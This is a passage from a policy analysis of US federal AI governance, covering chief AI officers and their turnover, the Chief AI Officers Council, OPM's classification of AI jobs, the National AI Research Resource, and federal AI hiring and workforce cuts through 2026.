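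Of these 80 officers, 71 also held another post, most often chief information officer. In interviews, some defended the arrangement, saying that deadlines were short, money was tight, and an insider already knew the agency's systems and people. A small agency might not have enough AI work to fill a full-time job. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated post, because the AI work was complex and questions from Congress, auditors and reporters took up their time.

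M-24-10 required chief AI officers to have expertise, but only 45 of the 80 had identifiable technology experience outside government, and fewer had worked specifically on AI. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a computer science professor. One person whom Wang and colleagues interviewed thought the council itself had too little knowledge of AI. Parker's warning that AI takes different skills from IT seems to have been right, but agencies usually gave the job to someone who already held another post, which she had suggested only as an exception.

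The officers' first big task still went fairly well. OMB wanted every agency to publish, by September 24, 2024, either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement that it did not use AI covered by the memo. Among the 35 largest agencies, 30 had done so by October 20, some of them a few weeks late. Only five of 40 agencies had published the plans due under the 2019 order, but comparing the two results exaggerates the improvement because the groups of agencies differ. Across all parent agencies, the 2024 figure was 64 percent, still far better than before. The officers probably helped, but so did OMB's template and the White House's close attention, and the study cannot separate these causes. Ho, who had called for the officers in 2023, co-wrote the study.

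Two years later, many of the posts were unsettled. GovCIO Media's roster, updated on October 19, 2026, covers 25 agencies and parts of agencies. It lists the officer as unknown for six of them, including the Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Another seven had acting officers, among them the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The roster relies partly on agency websites and LinkedIn profiles, so an agency whose officer is listed as unknown may have one. But if reporters who cover federal technology can't find out who is in charge, a member of the public with a complaint is unlikely to. Some officers now have "super intelligence" in their titles because Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

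Turnover has been high. The first officer at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency left after about six months, and the professor at Justice left after roughly a year. The roster shows only two officers, those at Agriculture and GSA, who have held the job since 2023.

Departures are harder to manage when a Chief AI Officer also holds another post. At Homeland Security and at Housing and Urban Development, the chief information officer had also been Chief AI Officer. After each left, a successor took over as chief information officer, but it was unclear from the roster whether the successor also became Chief AI Officer.

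Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, studied 27 former officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This would be expected if agencies gave the title mainly to experienced technology managers. At least 27 people had therefore left the post within about three years. Their later careers are weak evidence of how well they managed AI in office, and there is still no good study of whether agencies with full-time officers make fewer mistakes.

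### The council

Under M-25-21, the council is supposed to coordinate agencies' use of AI, check that they follow the rules and promote shared tools. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for making the council the main place where agencies coordinate AI adoption, which would address the gap Parker had identified. The plan also proposed a GSA program for sharing AI tools and use cases between agencies. This program comes close to her sixth recommendation, but the plan does not assign the council to find dozens of processes in the inventories.

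Denford and colleagues argue that the council's purpose has shifted from mainly building common rules and managing risk under Biden to getting AI into use faster under Trump. They compared the careers of 17 Biden-era members and nine Trump-era members and found that 89 percent of the Trump group had come from government jobs, compared with 19 percent of the Biden group. They conclude that the new council has more operational experience and that officers will now earn credit mainly for putting systems to work.

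The memos support the claim about purpose, but the career figures are much weaker evidence. Denford and colleagues classified Biden's council members by the job they had before joining and Trump's by their current job. People on a council of federal officials nearly always have a current job in government, so this method would have produced a large gap even if the two groups had identical careers. Their Trump-era list also includes the Justice Department's professor, who had left by early 2025. Wang and colleagues found that agencies had also filled nearly all the officer posts from inside government under Biden.

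OMB's lead over OSTP has grown since Biden's order. The Chief AI Officers Council's *Leadership & Members* page lists OSTP as a member and Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, as the leader. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, reported on July 31 that he was going back to Palantir, a data analytics company, after thousands of technologists had left federal service. The kind of joint leadership Parker proposed would at least have left the council with one leader when the other resigned.

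In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI. Much of its work concerns the government's dealings with companies and the public, but GovCIO Media reports that it will also advise on the government's AI strategy, and its members include the director of OPM. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so agencies may not learn until about February 2027 whether it wants to change how they use AI.

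## Finding and training people for government AI work

A Chief AI Officer needs staff who can build, buy or evaluate AI systems, and Parker wrote that agencies were short of such people. Agencies found it hard to identify the right candidates because few colleges then offered degrees in AI, and the field had no credential comparable to a law degree for lawyers. When Senator Alex Padilla of California asked about hiring, Parker also cited pay and the difficulty of knowing which skills an AI job requires as obstacles, according to Akin Gump.

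### Evidence of a shortage

Parker put leadership first among the government's needs, but Ho thought the shortage of technical talent was the biggest obstacle both to using AI in government and to regulating it. He cited the 2023 AI Index, an annual report from the Stanford institute where he is an associate director. About 65 percent of people with new AI doctorates went into industry, 28 percent into academia and less than 2 percent into government. These figures cover only a small part of the workforce agencies need, which also includes project managers and purchasing staff, and don't show how many graduates wanted a government job.

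Ho argued that higher pay would not be enough, because technical staff also want meaningful work. He described a Stanford doctoral student who gave up on government and went back to industry out of frustration with an agency's decades-old software and lack of advanced computing.

Ariga had similar evidence from an October 2021 discussion between GAO, technology officials and outside experts. One participant's agency, which was not named, had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. That figure covers only one agency and isn't specific to AI jobs, so it doesn't measure the AI shortage. Other participants said that federal pay was uncompetitive, that candidates would not wait out the slow hiring process, and that old technology kept agencies from making good use of the staff they had, a complaint Ho also made.

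The three workforce recommendations in Parker's written testimony would help agencies describe jobs and enlarge the pool of candidates, but would do little about pay or old computers.

### An occupational series for AI

OPM's *Hiring is Hard* describes how an agency classifies a job. A manager writes a job description, and a personnel specialist matches it to one of 609 classification standards. That standard determines the job's title, occupational series and pay level. Without a standard for AI, two agencies could put the same job in different series and ask for different qualifications. Parker hoped that an AI series would help agencies recognize people with the right skills.

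OPM published a list of 43 general and 14 technical competencies for AI work on July 6, 2023, seven weeks after the hearing. In April 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) told agencies that AI work could fall under several existing job series. The AI in Government Act had let OPM create a new series or update an existing one, and OPM did not create one.

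Under the guidance, a job counts as AI work if it meets four conditions:

- The work fits OPM's definition of AI work.
- The employee does it regularly and continuously.
- It takes up at least 25 percent of the employee's time.
- The agency would require advanced AI knowledge when hiring for the job.

An agency can add "AI" in parentheses to an employee's official title if they spend most of their time on AI. A statistician who spends a day and a half a week on AI could therefore hold an AI position without "AI" in the title.

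OPM used existing job series because AI work draws on several disciplines and differs between agencies. It later published a separate set of AI competencies for civil engineers, after surveying them and their supervisors (OPM, 2024). A civil engineer who uses AI to inspect bridges still has to know about bridges, so moving that person into an AI series may make little sense.

But OPM had created a separate job series for data science, another field that many agencies and professions share. It released the series in December 2021 to comply with a 2018 law, according to Edwards (2021), in *OPM Asks Agencies to Implement Classification, Qualification Standard for Data Science Jobs*. A separate series gives applicants one category to search for and makes employees easier to count.

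OPM's more recent *Job Titling Guidance in Alignment with Executive Order 14170* lets agencies advertise jobs under titles that applicants can find more easily. In one example, an agency can advertise a job officially titled "IT Specialist" as "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Engineer." However, anyone who counts AI staff by official title and series will miss that job.

In April 2026 OPM also replaced the classification standard for the information technology series, which covers many of these jobs. In *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*, Kupor (2026) named AI among the technologies changing IT work and warned that IT skills now go out of date faster than classification rules do. The 2023 list of AI competencies has the same problem, and a new AI series would have had it too if OPM had written its requirements too narrowly.

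A separate AI job series now looks unlikely because OPM is trying to reduce the number of series. *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (Hinton, 2026) proposed merging 115 little-used or outdated series, including bartending and elevator operation, neither of which had any employees left. OPM plans to keep publishing new standards until September 2027. Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (November 30, 2026) reported the start of a review that will eventually cover more than 600 series.

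Parker's eighth recommendation has therefore had mixed results. OPM finished the skills list and the classification guidance, and by April 2024 it had completed the staffing estimates and forecasts, which were due by law in July 2022. These give agencies much of the help she wanted, but not the single job category she expected.

### A national framework for AI jobs

An occupational series mainly serves federal personnel offices. Parker also wanted a description of AI jobs that colleges, companies and students could use, modeled on the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE) Framework. NIST led its development with government, industry and universities, and first published it in 2017. The framework divides cybersecurity into work roles and lists the tasks, knowledge and skills for each.

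One NICE role is incident response, which involves investigating and dealing with attacks on a network. Its tasks include working out how far an attack has spread and how urgent it is. The worker needs to know the main types of incident and how to respond to them, and needs skills such as containing malicious software. A college can design a course around this list, and an employer can use it to write a job advertisement or a practical test.

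An AI version could do the same for someone who tests models before an agency uses them. It might list tasks such as choosing test data and comparing error rates between groups of people, along with the statistical knowledge they require. This would help with the scarcity of AI degrees that Parker described, because applicants could show the relevant skills without one. The list would be hard to keep current, since a framework that takes years to agree on could describe jobs that have already changed.

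OPM's competencies partly serve this purpose for federal jobs, but they are not a national framework. In 2024 Peters and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to have NIST develop workforce frameworks for AI and other important technologies. It did not pass, and they reintroduced it in 2025. NIST has added AI security to the NICE Framework as a competency area. This helps cybersecurity staff but covers only a small part of AI work.

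### The National AI Research Resource

Parker's tenth recommendation was that Congress authorize and fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). AI research needs expensive computers and large amounts of data, which many universities can't afford. By providing shared access to both, the NAIRR would let more people take part, especially from groups and institutions with few resources, and so enlarge the pool of AI experts. Parker wrote that some of these experts "would likely choose to use their AI skills to support the Federal government."

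She gave no evidence for this last step, and Ho's figures suggest that the effect would be small. If the NAIRR produced 1,000 more AI PhD graduates and they took jobs in the same proportions, fewer than 20 would go into government. More might join if agencies improved their pay, hiring and equipment, but the NAIRR would not change any of those.

The government's CyberCorps scholarship program ties training to government work much more closely than Parker's NAIRR proposal would. CyberCorps pays for students' cybersecurity education and requires them to work in government after graduating. Parker's proposal includes no similar obligation for NAIRR users.

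The case for the NAIRR as a research program is better, because its benefits don't depend on anyone taking a federal job. Ho supported it because it would give researchers, students and small businesses secure access to computing and to government data, which he considered more reliable than much of what is on the web. As an example of public data's value, he said that free access to the government's Landsat satellite images had produced benefits of $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

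The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government, which contributed computing, software, data and other support. The CREATE AI Act, introduced in July 2023, would have established the full resource in law. Committees in both chambers approved versions of the bill in 2024, but it did not pass before that Congress ended. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, reintroduced it in 2025.

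The pilot was also much smaller than the task force's plan, which called for $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a center to run the NAIRR, offering up to $35 million over five years. This funding would pay for management and coordination, while most of the task force's proposed budget was for computing and data.

### Exchanges, fellowships and boot camps

All three recommendations would take years to produce new employees. Parker said at the hearing that the government "desperately" needed more expertise, according to MeriTalk, and also proposed bringing people in faster through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and the Presidential Innovation Fellows program.

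The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies, usually for up to two years. For example, a computer science professor could help an agency test a system and then return to teaching. Parker spoke of recruiting from both industry and academia, but the act does not allow exchanges with ordinary companies. The fellowship program can recruit from companies, and it places fellows in agencies for a limited term to work on technology projects.

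Both methods let a well-paid expert work for the government without committing to a career there. But experts may take their knowledge with them when they leave, and an agency with no permanent technical staff may be unable to maintain what a fellow built. Temporary experts would be most useful if they also trained the people who stayed.

Short, intensive boot camps could train existing employees. According to Akin Gump, Parker told Padilla that the occupational series would identify the skills to teach, and that Congress could fund the courses because the main difficulty was offering them on a large enough scale. A boot camp could teach a purchasing officer to question a vendor's test results, but not to work as a machine learning engineer.

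Parker was more cautious about using AI to make up for missing staff. When Senator Rosen asked about the shortage of cybersecurity workers, she said AI could make people more productive but was, at the time, more of a collaborative tool than a substitute for workers.

### The AI Leadership Training Act

Managers who never build AI also need to understand it. Peters and Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, had introduced the AI Leadership Training Act on May 11, 2023, five days before the hearing. It would have required OPM to train federal supervisors and managers every year on what AI can do, its risks, and the rules for buying, testing and using it. OPM would have had to update the course every two years, and the program would have ended after ten years.

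The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the bill by nine votes to one on May 17, the day after Parker testified. According to the committee's *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023), negotiations with Paul had added lessons on censorship, surveillance and the risks to constitutional rights. The bill would also have let Congress ask who wrote the training materials. Paul then proposed a GAO review of censorship and surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security. The committee rejected the proposal, and he cast the only vote against the bill.

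The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the program would cost $10 million through 2028, including five full-time employees, which was cheap for a program meant to reach managers across the government. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on November 2, 2023, according to BillTrack50, but went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Hiring, cuts and new recruitment

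President Biden's October 2023 order on AI started a government-wide hiring drive. OPM gave agencies special hiring powers for AI work. According to Government Executive (2024), one of these lasts through 2028 and covers staff needed to assess an agency's AI capacity and bring in technical employees. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 people hired for AI work. An OPM job fair that year had over 1,700 registered attendees and led to about 1,750 individual conversations with agencies, though these figures don't show how many people received job offers.

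The next administration cut the federal workforce sharply. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said in late 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left that year and 68,000 had joined. These totals cover every occupation, so they don't show how many AI specialists left. But the cuts did affect technical teams, including 18F, GSA's group of software developers and designers who helped other agencies, which GSA closed in March 2025.

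The administration began recruiting technologists again that December, when it announced the US Tech Force. The program aimed to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. That is five times the number of AI hires the Biden White House had counted by July 2024, although the Tech Force also covers other technical work. Its short terms have the same drawback as Parker's exchanges and fellowships.

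Newhouse's *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (2026) reported that Kupor was also promoting job sites for college students, shared job postings and technology recruiting programs, all of which the Biden administration had used. In August 2026, OPM told agencies to make technology recruiting central to their staffing plans and set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33 percent of hires from outside government, according to Newhouse's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*.

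That goal could bring in people with recent technical training, but it sets a share of outside hires rather than a number, so an agency that hires three people from outside meets it if one is early in their career. New graduates can't replace the experienced staff needed to supervise a risky system or challenge a vendor. According to Newhouse's *OPM touts 'hire-palooza' event for early-career employees*, OPM promoted a virtual hiring fair for early-career workers in October, but it was open only to people already in the federal hiring process, and a good-government group criticized OPM for giving out little information about it.
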